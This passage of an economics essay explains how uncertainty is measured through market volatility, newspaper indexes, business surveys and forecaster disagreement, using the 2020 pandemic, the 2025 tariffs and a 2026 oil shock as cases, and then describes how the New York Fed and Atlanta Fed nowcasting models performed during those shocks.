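Managers face no penalty for careless answers, so the answers need to be checked against outcomes. *Surveying business uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2022) compared answers to the American survey with what happened afterwards. Firms' expected growth strongly predicted their actual growth. Firms that gave a wider range of outcomes later made larger forecast errors and revised their forecasts by more. Stated uncertainty therefore fits the definition, since it varies with the size of the later error.

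This result concerns differences in uncertainty, and the measured level is probably too low. *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs*, a Stanford study of confidential survey data on US managers, finds that their forecasts of sales growth are right on average but that they underestimate how volatile it will be. If managers always state half of the correct figure, the index still doubles when true uncertainty doubles, so economists can use it to follow changes. But in a new kind of shock, managers may misjudge volatility by more or less than usual, and nobody can tell which until the outcomes are known. The study also finds that managers extrapolate too much from their firm's current growth, so their answers partly reflect the recent past.

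Surveys are slower than markets and newspapers, with results available 5 to 20 days after a survey starts. In March 2020 most of the answers came in the first half of the month, so Baker and colleagues considered the March figures too low. Andersson and colleagues make the same complaint about monthly surveys in general. The Decision Maker Panel is large enough that its economists could partly solve this problem by sorting the answers by date and following how firms' worries changed within the month. They also ask a simpler question, whether overall uncertainty is very high, high, medium, low or very low, and report the share of firms that choose one of the top two. These answers are quick to collect and easy to give, but economists can't compare them with the size of later errors, as they can with probabilities.

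Teams that already run a survey can add questions about a new event within weeks, but starting a new survey is expensive, and its first readings mean little without earlier ones for comparison. The American survey began in 2014, so in 2020 it had no data from an earlier recession.

Firms' uncertainty about their own sales also differs from uncertainty about the economy. In a normal year, most of a company's risks are specific to it, such as losing a big customer. Suppose these firm-specific risks have a standard deviation of 5 points and the risk common to all firms has one of 1 point. Each firm's uncertainty is $\sqrt{25+1}$, or 5.1. If the common risk rises to 5 points, each firm's uncertainty becomes $\sqrt{25+25}$, or 7.1, a rise of 39 percent. Uncertainty about the economy as a whole rises fivefold, because firm-specific risks largely cancel out across thousands of firms. Altig and colleagues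 give this as the reason uncertainty in firm surveys rose less in 2020 than measures of uncertainty about GDP. The survey figure is relevant to a firm deciding whether to hire, but it understates how much less predictable GDP has become.

### Disagreement among professional forecasters

The Philadelphia Federal Reserve Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters collects forecasts of US GDP growth once a quarter. Altig and colleagues measure disagreement as the standard deviation of the forecasts for the year ahead, across an average of 41 forecasters. For the UK they use a Bank of England survey with an average of 23. With so few forecasters, a single forecast can change the measure a great deal. If 22 forecasters expect zero growth and one expects −10 percent, the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points instead of zero.

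A simple identity shows when disagreement can stand for uncertainty. Suppose each forecaster has a whole distribution of outcomes in mind, and an economist pools all of these with equal weights. The variance of the pooled distribution is

$$\text{average of the forecasters' own variances}+\text{variance of their point forecasts}$$

Disagreement is the square root of the second term alone, so it is a good proxy for uncertainty only when the first term rises and falls with it.

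Altig and colleagues think disagreement among forecasters and uncertainty move together for GDP growth, at least when disagreement is high. This was plausible in the spring of 2020. Forecasters had no precedent, so they had to make their own assumptions about the length of lockdowns and the size of relief payments, and anyone who knew how much depended on those assumptions would have been unsure too. Low disagreement is a less reliable sign of low uncertainty, because forecasters who all adopt the same official assumption will agree closely, however doubtful the assumption is. Despite their reservations, Andersson and colleagues use disagreement as one of their indicators for the euro area, averaging it over forecasts for six variables, including GDP growth, consumer prices and interest rates.

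The February 2020 survey missed the crisis mainly because its results date from 14 February, before the crisis had reached the US economy. Forecasters had until 12 May to answer the next survey, so for about three months the latest available figure reflected forecasts made before the lockdowns. Once forecasters could respond to the shock, the American disagreement measure rose sharply, from 0.32 percentage points in the first survey to 2.74 in the second. The British survey closed somewhat earlier, on 24 April, but that was still a month after the stock market had reached its lowest point.

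### Which premises each measure meets

The April 2020 argument was that past relationships may not hold in a new kind of shock, that data arrive too late, and that policymakers need to know the uncertainty people perceive. Measures of current expectations address these concerns to different degrees.

| Measure | Avoids relying on past relationships | Delay | Whose perceptions it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
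| VIX | Yes | None while markets are open | Investors', mixed with a payment for risk |
| Daily EPU index | Yes | One day | Journalists', mixed with media attention |
| Twitter index | Yes | About a week | Users' who post about the economy |
| Business surveys | Yes | 5 to 20 days | Managers', about their own firms |
| Forecaster disagreement | Partly | Up to three months | Forecasters', but only where they differ |

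Forecaster disagreement is the weakest of these measures because many professional forecasters use models fitted to past data, so their answers depend partly on relationships that may no longer hold. It is also measured quarterly, which makes it as slow as much of the official data. Business surveys come closest to measuring what people perceive, but their results take longer to arrive than the VIX or newspaper-based measures, and that delay mattered in March 2020.

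The "yes" entries describe how economists construct each measure. Investors, journalists and managers still draw on their own experience, which is why even the VIX was low in January 2020.

The VIX gives a standard deviation in percent for share prices, and the business surveys give one for a firm's sales. Anyone can later compare these with the outcome. An EPU reading of 500 means roughly that newspapers are using certain words five times as often as they did on average between 1985 and 2009. To turn that into a range for GDP growth, economists need a model fitted to past data.

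## Where the measures agree and disagree

When Covid-19 struck, every measure of uncertainty jumped. The measures have agreed much less since then. After the United States announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, newspaper-based measures reached record highs, while companies' uncertainty about their own sales hardly changed. A year later, in the first full month of a war in the Middle East, the VIX rose by a third and the US Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index did not change.

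### Spring 2020

Altig and colleagues recorded how far nine indicators rose between January 2020 and their pandemic peaks.

| Measure | January 2020 | Rise to peak (percent) | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIX (one month) | 13.3 | 497 | 16 March |
| Implied volatility over two years | 16.2 | 108 | 18 March |
| Daily EPU index, US | 110.1 | 683 | 26 May |
| Twitter index | 139.8 | 594 | 22–28 April |
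| Firms' subjective uncertainty, US | 2.7 | 154 | April |
| Firms' subjective uncertainty, UK | 4.3 | 91 | April |
| Forecaster disagreement, US | 0.3 | 755 | Second quarter |
| Forecaster disagreement, UK | 0.5 | 1,960 | Second quarter |
| Index of Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng | 0.8 | 36 | March |

The figures in the VIX row don't quite match. A rise from 13.3 to the record of 82.7 is 522 percent, not 497 percent. A 497 percent rise would have to start from about 13.9.

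The percentage increases cannot be used to rank the measures, because each depends on where the measure started. A rise of 3 points is 600 percent from a base of 0.5 but 60 percent from a base of 5. British forecasters nearly agreed with one another in January, so almost any disagreement would have multiplied their figure. Firms' uncertainty about their sales rose by almost the same amount in the United States and Britain, about 4.2 and 3.9 percentage points. Brexit had already made British firms uncertain before the pandemic, so their increase was 91 percent, compared with 154 percent for American firms. British firms still ended up less sure of their sales, at about 8.2 points compared with 6.9.

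The choice of dates also matters. The EPU figure compares January with a single day in May, when the index must have stood at about 860. Its weekly averages reached a little over 500 in March and April, and Baker and colleagues put the March average at almost 400. From a January level of around 100, the rise is about 400 percent using weekly averages and about 300 percent using the March average.

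The two implied volatilities differ because they cover different horizons. Variances add up over time, so the two-year figure is roughly an average over 24 months. It peaked at about 33.7. If the first of those months had a volatility of 82.7, the other 23 must have averaged about 30. Options traders were therefore pricing in a month of extreme turbulence, then nearly two years of volatility at almost twice the January level. (This treats two peaks that came two days apart as simultaneous, and both include a payment for risk.)

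The measures rank very differently when each is compared with its own past. The index of Jurado and colleagues had the smallest rise in the table, yet it reached a record. Disagreement among American forecasters rose more than eightfold but stayed below its 1970s peak, and two-year implied volatility stayed below its level in the financial crisis. Andersson and colleagues rescale each series by its own average and standard deviation. On that scale, the outbreak is the largest uncertainty shock of recent times in both the index of Jurado and colleagues and forecaster disagreement in the euro area. This method works well for series with a long history, but it would exaggerate any large rise in the business surveys, which had only a few calm years of data before 2020.

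The measures also peaked at different times. The VIX began to climb in late February, peaked in mid-March, was falling by the end of the month and was below 30 by early May. Share prices hit their low on 23 March, 34 percent below their February level, and had recovered three-quarters of the loss by the end of May. The Twitter index, the business surveys and the newspaper index peaked later, while job losses were still mounting, and firms' uncertainty remained extreme in late June. In Britain, about half of firms still named Covid-19 as their largest source of uncertainty in late July.

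Altig and colleagues describe this as a difference between Wall Street and Main Street. Investors were probably pricing large listed companies, whose shares were recovering, while owners of small firms had no such recovery to look at. Part of the March peak in the VIX was probably also fear, which can subside faster than uncertainty. The VIX covers only the next 30 days, while the surveys ask about a whole year, and in April 2020 it was easier to predict whether shops would be open in two weeks than at Christmas. But the difference in horizon can't be the main reason, because two-year implied volatility fell back in much the same way as the VIX.

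### The tariffs of 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump declared a national emergency and announced tariffs on imports from 90 nations. SIFMA (2025), the trade association of the US securities industry, reports that the S&P 500 fell 11.5 percent by 8 April and rallied the next day, when Trump paused the higher rates for most countries.

Newspaper coverage had reflected the policy change well before that. The monthly EPU index rose from 95 in October 2024, just before the presidential election, to 229 in February 2025, according to FRED. Martinez (2025) reported in *US economic policy uncertainty at record high* that US policy uncertainty reached a record 715.59 in April 2025, 413 percent higher than a year earlier.

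The index comes in several versions. The monthly series that FRED carries under the plain name combines the newspaper count with expiring tax provisions and disagreement among forecasters, which move more slowly. Baker, Bloom and Davis, in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*, also publish a version based on newspapers alone, which runs much higher. The newspaper version stood at 290 in December 2025 and 387 in January 2026, while the combined one stood at 205 and 266. Comparing a reading from one version with a baseline from the other can therefore show a jump that didn't happen or hide one that did.

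The market's reaction was milder, though stronger than some accounts suggest. In their September 2025 article, Ahir and colleagues give a VIX of 32 for April and conclude that this was not a large spike by past standards. That figure is a monthly average, which SIFMA puts at 31.97. The highest daily close was 52.33 on 8 April, according to Convex's daily table, *VIX Index in 2025*, or about three times the level at the start of the year. It implies a standard deviation of about 15 percent for share prices over the next month, compared with 24 percent at the March 2020 peak. The monthly average hides the April peak because panic and relief came in the same month.

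The VIX was about 22 at the beginning of April, but one-month realized volatility then reached nearly 43 percent, the highest since 2020, according to Cboe's *Index Insights* (2025). Share prices therefore moved about twice as much as options had implied.

The surveys of firms gave a different result. Ahir and colleagues report that neither the American Survey of Business Uncertainty nor the British panel showed a surge in uncertainty through June 2025. The tariffs did affect the answers, however, as American firms had raised their sales forecasts after the November 2024 election and lowered them in the spring, once the tariff disputes began. A manager can become gloomier without becoming less certain. The manager in the earlier example expected growth of 2.2 percent with an uncertainty of 5.6 points. If the manager subtracts 2 points from all five possible growth rates, expected growth falls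 to 0.2 percent and uncertainty stays at 5.6 points.

The model-based estimate came much later, in February 2026, when Londono and Ma published an update of Jurado and colleagues' method with data to June 2025. They found that uncertainty had risen moderately since mid-2024, and that nearly all of the rise came from trade. Their forecasts allowed for companies rushing to import goods before the tariffs took effect, but still missed the trade figures by wide margins. Uncertainty about everything else was close to its historical average.

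The index rose so little partly because it is an average. About a fifth of its series cover trade, so if uncertainty about trade rises by half and nothing else changes, the index rises by only 10 percent.

Londono and Ma also classified each series' forecast errors as good or bad surprises, based on whether high values of the series usually accompany a strong or a weak economy. In the first half of 2025, about 77 percent of the trade series had good surprises, compared with 38 percent of the output series and 23 percent of the employment series. For output, the share is usually 20 to 25 percent in a recession and 60 to 65 percent in a strong expansion, so 38 percent was unremarkable. The rise in uncertainty came mostly from net exports that were higher than the model predicted, so it would have been wrong to read it as a warning of bad news.

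The measures imply very different outcomes for the economy. Ahir and colleagues reason that a rise in uncertainty as large as the text measures indicated could have caused a global recession, that one as large as the market measures indicated would only have slowed growth, and that the surveys implied little change. They concluded that actual uncertainty was somewhere in between, above its long-run level but below the peaks of 2008 and 2020. One reason they give for not relying on the market and firm measures alone is that these cover only the near term and mostly the United States, so they may miss longer-term uncertainty elsewhere.

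US growth in 2025 counts against the most alarming reading. GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the second quarter, when the tariffs were announced, and in October the International Monetary Fund still projected 2.0 percent for the year. But growth is weak evidence about uncertainty because it depends on many other things, and Ahir and colleagues note that the effects of uncertainty usually take 6 to 18 months to appear.

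### The war and oil shock of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was soon disrupted. The strikes seem to have surprised investors, since oil prices had hardly moved beforehand, according to FRED Blog's *How markets have responded to military action against Iran*. Even after the attack, traders took time to grasp the scale of the disruption. Brent, the European benchmark, eventually rose by $50 a barrel, but it rose far less in the first week.

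The monthly averages below come from two series, the combined EPU index in FRED and FRED's *CBOE Volatility Index*.

| Month of 2026 | EPU index | VIX |
|---|---|---|
| January | 266 | 16.2 |
| February | 267 | 19.2 |
| March | 267 | 25.6 |
| April | 212 | 19.8 |

The war began on the last day of February, so March is the first month that reflects it. The EPU index did not move in March and fell by a fifth in April. The VIX rose by a third in March and lost most of that gain in April. As in 2025, its highest daily closes were above the monthly averages. It closed at 31.05 on 27 March and at 25.25 two trading days later, according to FRED.

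Another text measure, the geopolitical risk index, did respond. Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello compute it from newspaper coverage of wars, terrorism and international tension. It rose to levels last seen after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Aris (2026), in *Gulf war tensions push geopolitical risk index to 9/11 highs*. Econbrowser's *Geopolitical, Financial Risk and Economic Policy Uncertainty*, a blog post from the first days of March, already showed that neither policy uncertainty nor the VIX was similarly elevated.

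The EPU index may have missed the war partly because of what it counts. An article about a burning tanker and the price of petrol need not mention Congress, the Federal Reserve or regulation. The combined version also includes tax provisions, and a war does not change their expiry dates. The index was already high, having risen 29 percent between December and January, so coverage of the war may have replaced coverage of earlier worries. The United States was also less exposed than Europe. From mid-March Brent cost noticeably more than American crude, which the St. Louis Fed's economists attribute to Europe's dependence on Gulf oil. Andersson and colleagues describe policy uncertainty in the euro area as elevated because of the war.

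An index of realized volatility also showed little at first. Garcia-Castro (2026) reported that the index he computes with Ariño from shares, bonds, exchange rates and oil reached 102.3 on 5 March. That was its first reading above 100 since the tariff announcement, but it was very close to the index's long-run average of 100, given a standard deviation of 25. Much of this is due to the method, which gives each day's squared price change a weight of 5 percent and the previous estimate the rest. By 5 March, the four trading days since the war began had a combined weight of only $1-0.95^4$, or about 19 percent. In a paper dated nine days later, Garcia-Castro and Ariño list the conflict among the notable spikes in their global index.

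Markets were calm again by the summer. The VIX closed at 17.44 on 20 May, while crude oil was above $100 a barrel, according to the asset manager State Street. FRED data show the VIX between about 17 and 19 in late June, and its three-month version at 17.56 at the end of August (*CBOE S&P 500 3-Month Volatility Index*). State Street argues that this is nothing new, because the link between policy uncertainty and implied volatility has been much weaker since late 2016.

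Andersson and colleagues find a similar split in the euro area. Measures of policy and geopolitical uncertainty have stayed high for years, while those tied to short-term financial and economic conditions have fallen back to fairly low levels. The index of Jurado and colleagues, which Andersson and colleagues follow to April 2026, has been steadier than the text and market measures outside the financial crisis and the pandemic. In these data, the two groups of measures disagree over policy and war and agree when the economy is collapsing. This makes sense if they measure different things. A tariff dispute gives journalists plenty to write about but may barely change the range of outcomes for a large company's share price over the next month.

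### What the readings of 2020 predicted

Measures in such different units are easier to compare by their implied effects on output, but estimating those effects requires a model. Baker and colleagues had already done this in April 2020 with their model of past disasters. They treated the 28 percent fall in US share prices as the shock to the outlook and the rise in the VIX as the shock to uncertainty, dated both to the second quarter and set every other shock to zero. The model projected GDP 9 percent below its year-earlier level in the second quarter and 11 percent below in the fourth, with year-on-year declines continuing for another five quarters.

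In the current official accounts, GDP in the fourth quarter of 2020 was about 1 percent below its level a year earlier. The projected depth of the fall was nearly right, since output dropped by about 9.1 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, but the projected duration was badly wrong. The model's 90 percent interval reached down to a fall of nearly 20 percent. If the interval was roughly symmetric, its upper end was a fall of about 2 percent, so the actual fall was slightly smaller than any in the range.

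The error comes mainly from using past disasters to turn a forward-looking input into a forecast. Those disasters, all between 1987 and 2017, include no case in which a rich country closed much of its economy on purpose, replaced the lost incomes and then reopened. Baker and colleagues, who presented the exercise as an illustration, expected any error to go the other way. They thought the damage might be worse than projected because firms were cutting research and training, schools had closed, and the switch to working from home might lower productivity.

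The VARs that Altig and colleagues published that September look more successful. They used four uncertainty measures, one at a time, to estimate how far industrial production falls after a rise in uncertainty as large as that of 2020. The estimated fall was 12 percent with the index of Jurado and colleagues, close to that with the VIX, and 19 percent with forecaster disagreement. The EPU index gave a fall closer to 19 percent, with an earlier trough and a faster recovery. The estimated effects on employment were somewhat smaller. Actual production fell 17 percent and had regained half of that by July, a path most like the EPU estimate.

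The match is partly due to hindsight, because the models' data included the collapse. Judging by the versions whose data end in December 2019, models built only on earlier data would have implied a milder slump with the right shape, except for the model that uses the VIX.

Forecaster disagreement has a further problem. The survey is quarterly and the model monthly, so Altig and colleagues filled in the months between surveys by drawing a straight line from one to the next. For March 2020 this gives about 1.1 points, a third of the way from the February figure to the May one. Forecasters were not surveyed in March, so the figure depends partly on answers they gave two months later.

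These models also need an assumption about cause and effect within a month. If uncertainty rises and share prices fall in the same month, the economist has to decide which moved first. Altig and colleagues put uncertainty first, which tends to attribute other changes in that month to it. The results were very similar when they put it last. But they warn that causal claims remain difficult, because governments respond to economic conditions they expect, and those responses also create uncertainty.

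A much simpler model circulated just before the tariffs. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the EPU index lowers real GDP by 0.2 percentage points. Econbrowser's *Economic Policy Uncertainty since 1985, Impact on GDP* reproduced this result. The index had already risen by about two standard deviations since February, which would imply a loss of about 0.4 points. But the model includes only GDP and the index, so if something else both raises uncertainty and lowers output, the model counts the lost output as an effect of uncertainty.

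### Past volatility or uncertainty about the future?

The most awkward result for all these estimates comes from David Berger, Ian Dew-Becker and Stefano Giglio, who in 2020 separated two kinds of news about the stock market. A price crash raises realized volatility, while news of a dangerous upcoming election, arriving on a quiet day, raises option prices but not realized volatility. Berger and his coauthors found that contractions tend to follow the first kind of shock and that the second has no significant effect on the economy. Garcia-Castro and Ariño cite this work as a reason to distinguish realized volatility from uncertainty.

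If this is right, a VAR that puts the VIX first may attribute damage from the shocks themselves to uncertainty. The shocks and the uncertainty were almost impossible to tell apart in March 2020, because prices were swinging violently and investors expected the swings to continue. The 11 percent projection attributed about half of the lost output to uncertainty, and most of that half would have to come from something else.

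The VIX could still measure uncertainty accurately, because uncertainty could be high without causing a recession. Policymakers would need the reading to judge how wide the range of outcomes is, but they could not use it to forecast a downturn.

The historical record supports the finding only in part. Altig and colleagues list the five greatest episodes of realized share price volatility. Four of them, in 1929, 1933, 2008 and 2020, were part of the worst economic crises of the past hundred years. The largest, in October 1987, led to no recession. Similarly, realized volatility in April 2025 was the highest since 2020, but the economy grew briskly that quarter. So realized volatility is not a reliable signal either.

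Other evidence suggests that uncertainty about the future does change behavior. In an experiment with Swiss managers, which Andersson and colleagues cite, Andreas Dibiasi, Heiner Mikosch and Samad Sarferaz found that greater uncertainty significantly reduced the investment the managers expected to make. An experiment separates uncertainty from the bad news that usually comes with it, though managers may not invest what they say they would. A finding about share prices also may not apply to a factory owner who doesn't know next year's tariff.

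### The estimate for the euro area

Andersson and colleagues at the European Central Bank tried to isolate this second kind of uncertainty. They fitted a seven-variable VAR that included the EPU index, GDP growth, investment and inflation to euro area data from 2001 to the first quarter of 2026. They picked ten episodes in which politics plausibly raised uncertainty for reasons unrelated to the business cycle, such as the Brexit referendum, the French snap election of 2024 and three waves of US tariff escalation. They kept only versions of the model in which an uncertainty shock explains most of the movement in the EPU index during those episodes.

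After a typical shock (one standard deviation), business investment falls by 1.2 percent and household consumption by 0.4 percent, with the strongest effects after about three quarters. The same model produced the estimate of about 0.4 percentage points of lost growth, most of it through investment.

The choice of episodes is the weak point. A tariff announcement raises uncertainty, but it also directly cuts expected exports. Because the economists require uncertainty to explain the index in those quarters, they may attribute to uncertainty some of the damage that the tariff did. However, the model also identifies separate demand and supply shocks, which should absorb part of the direct effect.

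As a check, Andersson and colleagues used the price of gold, assuming that investors buy gold when uncertainty rises unexpectedly. From 170 political and economic events since 2000, they kept the quarters in which the EPU index jumped and gold rose on the day of the event, which left 21 observations. The estimated effects were larger, with falls of about 2 percent in investment, 0.7 percent in consumption and 1 percent in GDP. In both sets of estimates, uncertainty lowers output and investment falls most, but the effects estimated with gold are more than one and a half times as large. The gold model also includes separate dummy variables for the first two quarters of 2020, so the largest shock in the sample contributes nothing to the estimate.

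GDP growth still fell after an uncertainty shock when European implied volatility or the index of Jurado and colleagues replaced the EPU index. But the measures pick out different events. The five largest spikes in European implied volatility came with the collapse of the dot-com boom, the financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The tariffs of 2025 are not among them, or among the dominant episodes in the index of Jurado and colleagues. The estimated loss of 0.4 points therefore depends on the EPU index, the only one of the three measures that registered the tariffs as a major shock.

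## Nowcasting the shock itself with faster data

In late March 2020 the American economy was already collapsing, but the first official GDP figure for the worst quarter did not come out until 30 July. Nowcasts address this delay by estimating the present or very recent state of the economy before official figures appear. But they estimate only how far output has fallen so far, not how wide the range of future outcomes is.

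Uncertainty about the present adds to uncertainty about the future because every forecast starts from an estimate of current conditions. Suppose a forecast of year-end GDP has a typical error of 3 points for today's level and 4 points for the change from now until then. If the errors are independent, the total uncertainty is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ points, and a perfect nowcast would reduce it only to 4. In the spring of 2020, much of the uncertainty was about future lockdowns and vaccines, which no data on the present could resolve.

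### From a data release to a new estimate

The Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Atlanta publish the best-known American nowcasts. The New York Fed launched its Staff Nowcast in April 2016. It is a dynamic factor model, which treats each of many economic series as the sum of its usual value, a response to a few common factors, and some noise of its own. With a single factor $f_t$, series $i$ in month $t$ is

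$$y_{i,t}=\mu_i+\lambda_i f_t+e_{i,t}$$

*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version of the model in full. The model uses 35 monthly and quarterly series, from payrolls and retail sales to surveys of factory managers. One factor affects all of them, including GDP growth, so anything that changes the estimate of that factor also changes the estimate of GDP growth. Other factors affect only surveys, prices or the labor market.

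Before each release, the model predicts the figure. The gap between the published figure and the prediction is the "news", and the GDP estimate changes by the news multiplied by a weight. For a series that moves one for one with the factor, the change is

$$\text{revision}=\beta\times\frac{P}{P+R}\times(y-\hat y)$$

Here $y$ is the published figure and $\hat y$ is the prediction. $\beta$ is how many points GDP growth changes when the factor rises by one, $P$ is the variance of the error in the current estimate of the factor, and $R$ is the variance of the series' own noise. A noisy series has a large $R$ and therefore a small weight.

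Suppose the nowcast is 2.0 percent, with $\beta=2$, $P=1$ and, for retail sales, $R=3$. The weight is $2\times\frac{1}{4}=0.5$. The model predicted that sales rose by 0.4 percent in May, but the published figure is −0.1 percent. The news is −0.5, so the nowcast falls by 0.25 points to 1.75 percent. The estimate of the factor also falls, which lowers the predictions for May's industrial production and payrolls before those figures come out.

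The release also shrinks the error variance of the factor from $P$ to $PR/(P+R)$, here from 1 to 0.75. The typical error in GDP growth that comes from not knowing the factor falls from 2 points to about 1.7. This formula doesn't include the news, so if retail sales had fallen by 50 percent, the nowcast would have dropped by about 25 points and its error band would have narrowed just as much as it did here. A shocking figure can raise the model's estimate of uncertainty only if the model includes changing volatility or some similar addition.

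GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, stays closer to the national accounts. It forecasts 13 components of GDP from the monthly source data that BEA uses, then adds them up (*GDPNow*, 2026). It uses a factor only to fill in monthly figures that are not out yet.

A single data release can move a nowcast a lot, even in an ordinary quarter. On 25 November, the Atlanta Fed (2026) put growth in the fourth quarter of 2026 at 2.9 percent. Two days later, an early report on trade and inventories cut this to 1.9 percent, mainly because the estimated fall in net exports more than tripled. On 1 December, a manufacturing survey and construction data raised it to 3.1 percent. The estimate for consumer spending growth jumped from 2.1 to 3.3 percent that day. Neither release measures consumer spending, so the jump probably came from the survey changing the factor. By 4 December, after the monthly jobs report,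 the nowcast had fallen to 1.8 percent.

### The record of 2020

On 30 April 2020, the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2020) first estimated that GDP would fall at an annual rate of 12.1 percent in the second quarter. By then tens of millions of Americans had filed for unemployment benefits. The Atlanta Fed warned that the model reflected Covid-19 only through reports already published and did not anticipate its effect on later ones. As the April data came in, the estimate dropped to −40.4 percent on 28 May. The final nowcast was −32.1 percent, Xinhua (2020) reported the day before the official release. The first official figure was −32.9 percent, so GDPNow missed by 0.8 points, while the economists' consensus of −34.8 percent missed by 1.9.

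The New York Fed's estimate of GDP growth for the second quarter of 2020 was about right in May but then rose too high. It stood at −35.5 percent on 29 May, as Sengezer (2020) reported in *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 falls to -35.5%*. A week later, labor, survey and trade data that were better than the model had predicted raised it by 10 points. On 24 July it was −14.3 percent, compared with −34.7 percent for GDPNow, according to the blog Calculated Risk's *Q2 GDP Forecasts* (2020). The last estimate, reported in FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q3 2020 rises to 16.8%* (2020), was −13.7 percent, about 19 points too high.

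The difference in method probably explains much of this. A factor model raises its growth estimate when monthly data are better than predicted, and the data for May and June were much better. But output could rise for two months after the April collapse and still be far below its level in the previous quarter. GDPNow adds up spending on each component of GDP, so by late July it had measured most of the drop directly.

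The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021 because wild swings in the data made the model hard to estimate, and brought it back in September 2023. Liberty Street Economics, the bank's blog, explains what changed. The size of shocks can now drift over time, and single months can have outliers, which the model in the technical paper limits to between two and five times the normal size. One factor's past values can affect another factor, so some groups of series can lead others. A separate Covid factor operates only from March to September 2020. The new version uses data back to 1985, while the old one used only the last 15 years.

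To test the new version, Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what it would have shown each week, using only the data available at the time. Its final estimate for the second quarter of 2020 was −36.6 percent, much better than the original's. But in early May, when the April job losses came out, its estimate fell to −143.1 percent, which is impossible because an economy cannot lose more than all of its output. Its first estimate for the third quarter, a further fall of 54.1 percent, suggests that the model carried the April collapse forward, because its weights come from times when bad months tend to follow bad months. The May jobs data changed that third-quarter estimate to a rise of 38.0 percent. The final estimate was 24.9 percent, against a first official figure of 33.1 percent.

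Even this reconstruction benefited from hindsight, because it includes the Covid factor from 1 April 2020, before anyone had designed it. The model still missed the first-quarter downturn. The economy shut down in the last two weeks of the quarter, and closed shops already pointed to a contraction. Yet just before the official release, the model estimated growth of 0.6 percent, while the first official figure was a fall of 4.8 percent.

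The errors were slow to return to normal. The reconstructed model's final estimate had a root-mean-square error of about 1.1 points from 2006 to 2019 and about 2.8 points from the end of 2020 to early 2023, and two months of extra data hardly reduced the later figure. Higgins and McTier (2022), in *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic*, found that GDPNow's average error rose from about 0.5 points in the five and a half years before the pandemic to 1.9 points after it began. Professional forecasters' errors grew by nearly as much.

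### Fat tails and unequal responses

Several of the New York Fed's changes follow earlier work by Juan Antolin-Diaz, Thomas Drechsel and Ivan Petrella, as Fulcrum (2023), an investment firm that uses their model, points out. One concerns the timing of responses to a shock. In the simplest factor model, every series responds in the same month and in fixed proportions. But car sales may collapse at once and then rebound as people make the purchases they postponed, while payrolls fall and recover slowly. A model that ignores this difference can mistake the rebound in car sales for a boom. Antolin-Diaz and his coauthors let each series have its own pattern of leads and lags.

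Their other change deals with extreme figures. As Carriero and colleagues summarize it, the model adds a separate error with Student-t tails to each observation. Each error affects only one series in one month. In a simple model of this type, a surprise of $z$ standard deviations gets the weight $(\nu+1)/(\nu+z^2)$, where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom. With $\nu=4$, a surprise of 1 has a weight of 1, and a surprise of 10 has a weight of about 0.05, so the larger surprise moves the estimate only about half as much as the smaller one.

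Giving little weight to an extreme figure until other series confirm it protects the nowcast from one-off events, such as a strike that halves one month's car output. It also delays the nowcast's response when the figure is the first sign of a real collapse. If thirty series plunge together, one large fall in the common factor is much more probable than thirty unrelated errors, so the estimate should drop quickly. But the series come out on different dates, and in March 2020 confirmation took weeks.

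### Weekly and daily data

Weekly data arrive sooner than monthly data. On 26 March 2020, the US Department of Labor reported that 3.3 million people had filed new claims for unemployment benefits in the week ending 21 March. The monthly employment report came out eight days later and missed most of the losses. According to *A nowcasting approach to generate timely estimates of Mexican economic activity* (2021), earlier Mexican models failed to predict the falls in economic activity in 2020 because they relied on traditional data.

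That spring the economists Daniel Lewis, Karel Mertens and James Stock introduced the Weekly Economic Index. It measures the common movement in ten daily and weekly series, including jobless claims, retail sales, steel production, electricity output and fuel sales. They scaled it to GDP, so a reading of −5 corresponds to GDP about 5 percent below its level a year earlier. Economists also used private data. Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard, tracked card spending and small-business revenues, and Google published data on visits to shops and workplaces, based on phone locations.

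To turn any of these into a figure for GDP, economists need a weight estimated from past cycles. Suppose that in an earlier recession weekly claims rose from 300,000 to 650,000 and GDP fell by 4 percent. In the spring of 2020 claims rose from about 240,000 to an average of 3.3 million. The earlier recession implies a 35 percent fall in GDP if GDP falls in proportion to the number of extra claims, but a 14 percent fall if it falls in proportion to the logarithm of claims. The actual fall was about 9 percent. Both rules fit the earlier recession exactly, and the data from before 2020 contain no event large enough to show which is better.

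The composition of a shock can also differ from anything in the past. Higgins and McTier found that consumer spending on services, 45 percent of GDP, had been one of the smaller sources of error in GDPNow before the pandemic. It then became one of the largest. The huge swings in mid-2020 also distorted the equations for state and local government spending for several quarters, until the Atlanta Fed introduced an adjusted version in early 2022. (Dropping or rescaling the pandemic months helps here for the same reason as in a VAR.)

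New data sources often cover no past business cycles. Google measured visits against a baseline of five weeks in January and early February 2020. That baseline included no recession or spring, so economists could not separate the effect of a lockdown on park visits from the effect of warm weather. Card spending also rises when shoppers switch from cash to cards, even if they spend no more overall. The Weekly Economic Index goes back further, to 2008, but covers only one recession before the pandemic.

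The fast signals were sometimes wrong about direction too. IHS Markit's *US Monthly GDP Index for July 2020* (2020) forecast third-quarter growth of 28.7 percent at an annual rate. Small-business revenues had been falling since early July, and the Weekly Economic Index pointed to weaker growth than the forecast. The first official figure was higher, at 33.1 percent.

Past performance may not even show which method to use in a shock. *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting* (2023) compares a model that picks out a few useful predictors with one that also includes common factors. The factors improved the nowcasts substantially during the pandemic but made no significant difference in stable periods. An economist choosing between the two models in 2019 based on past performance would have had little reason to include the factors.

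### Gold, a shutdown and an oil shock

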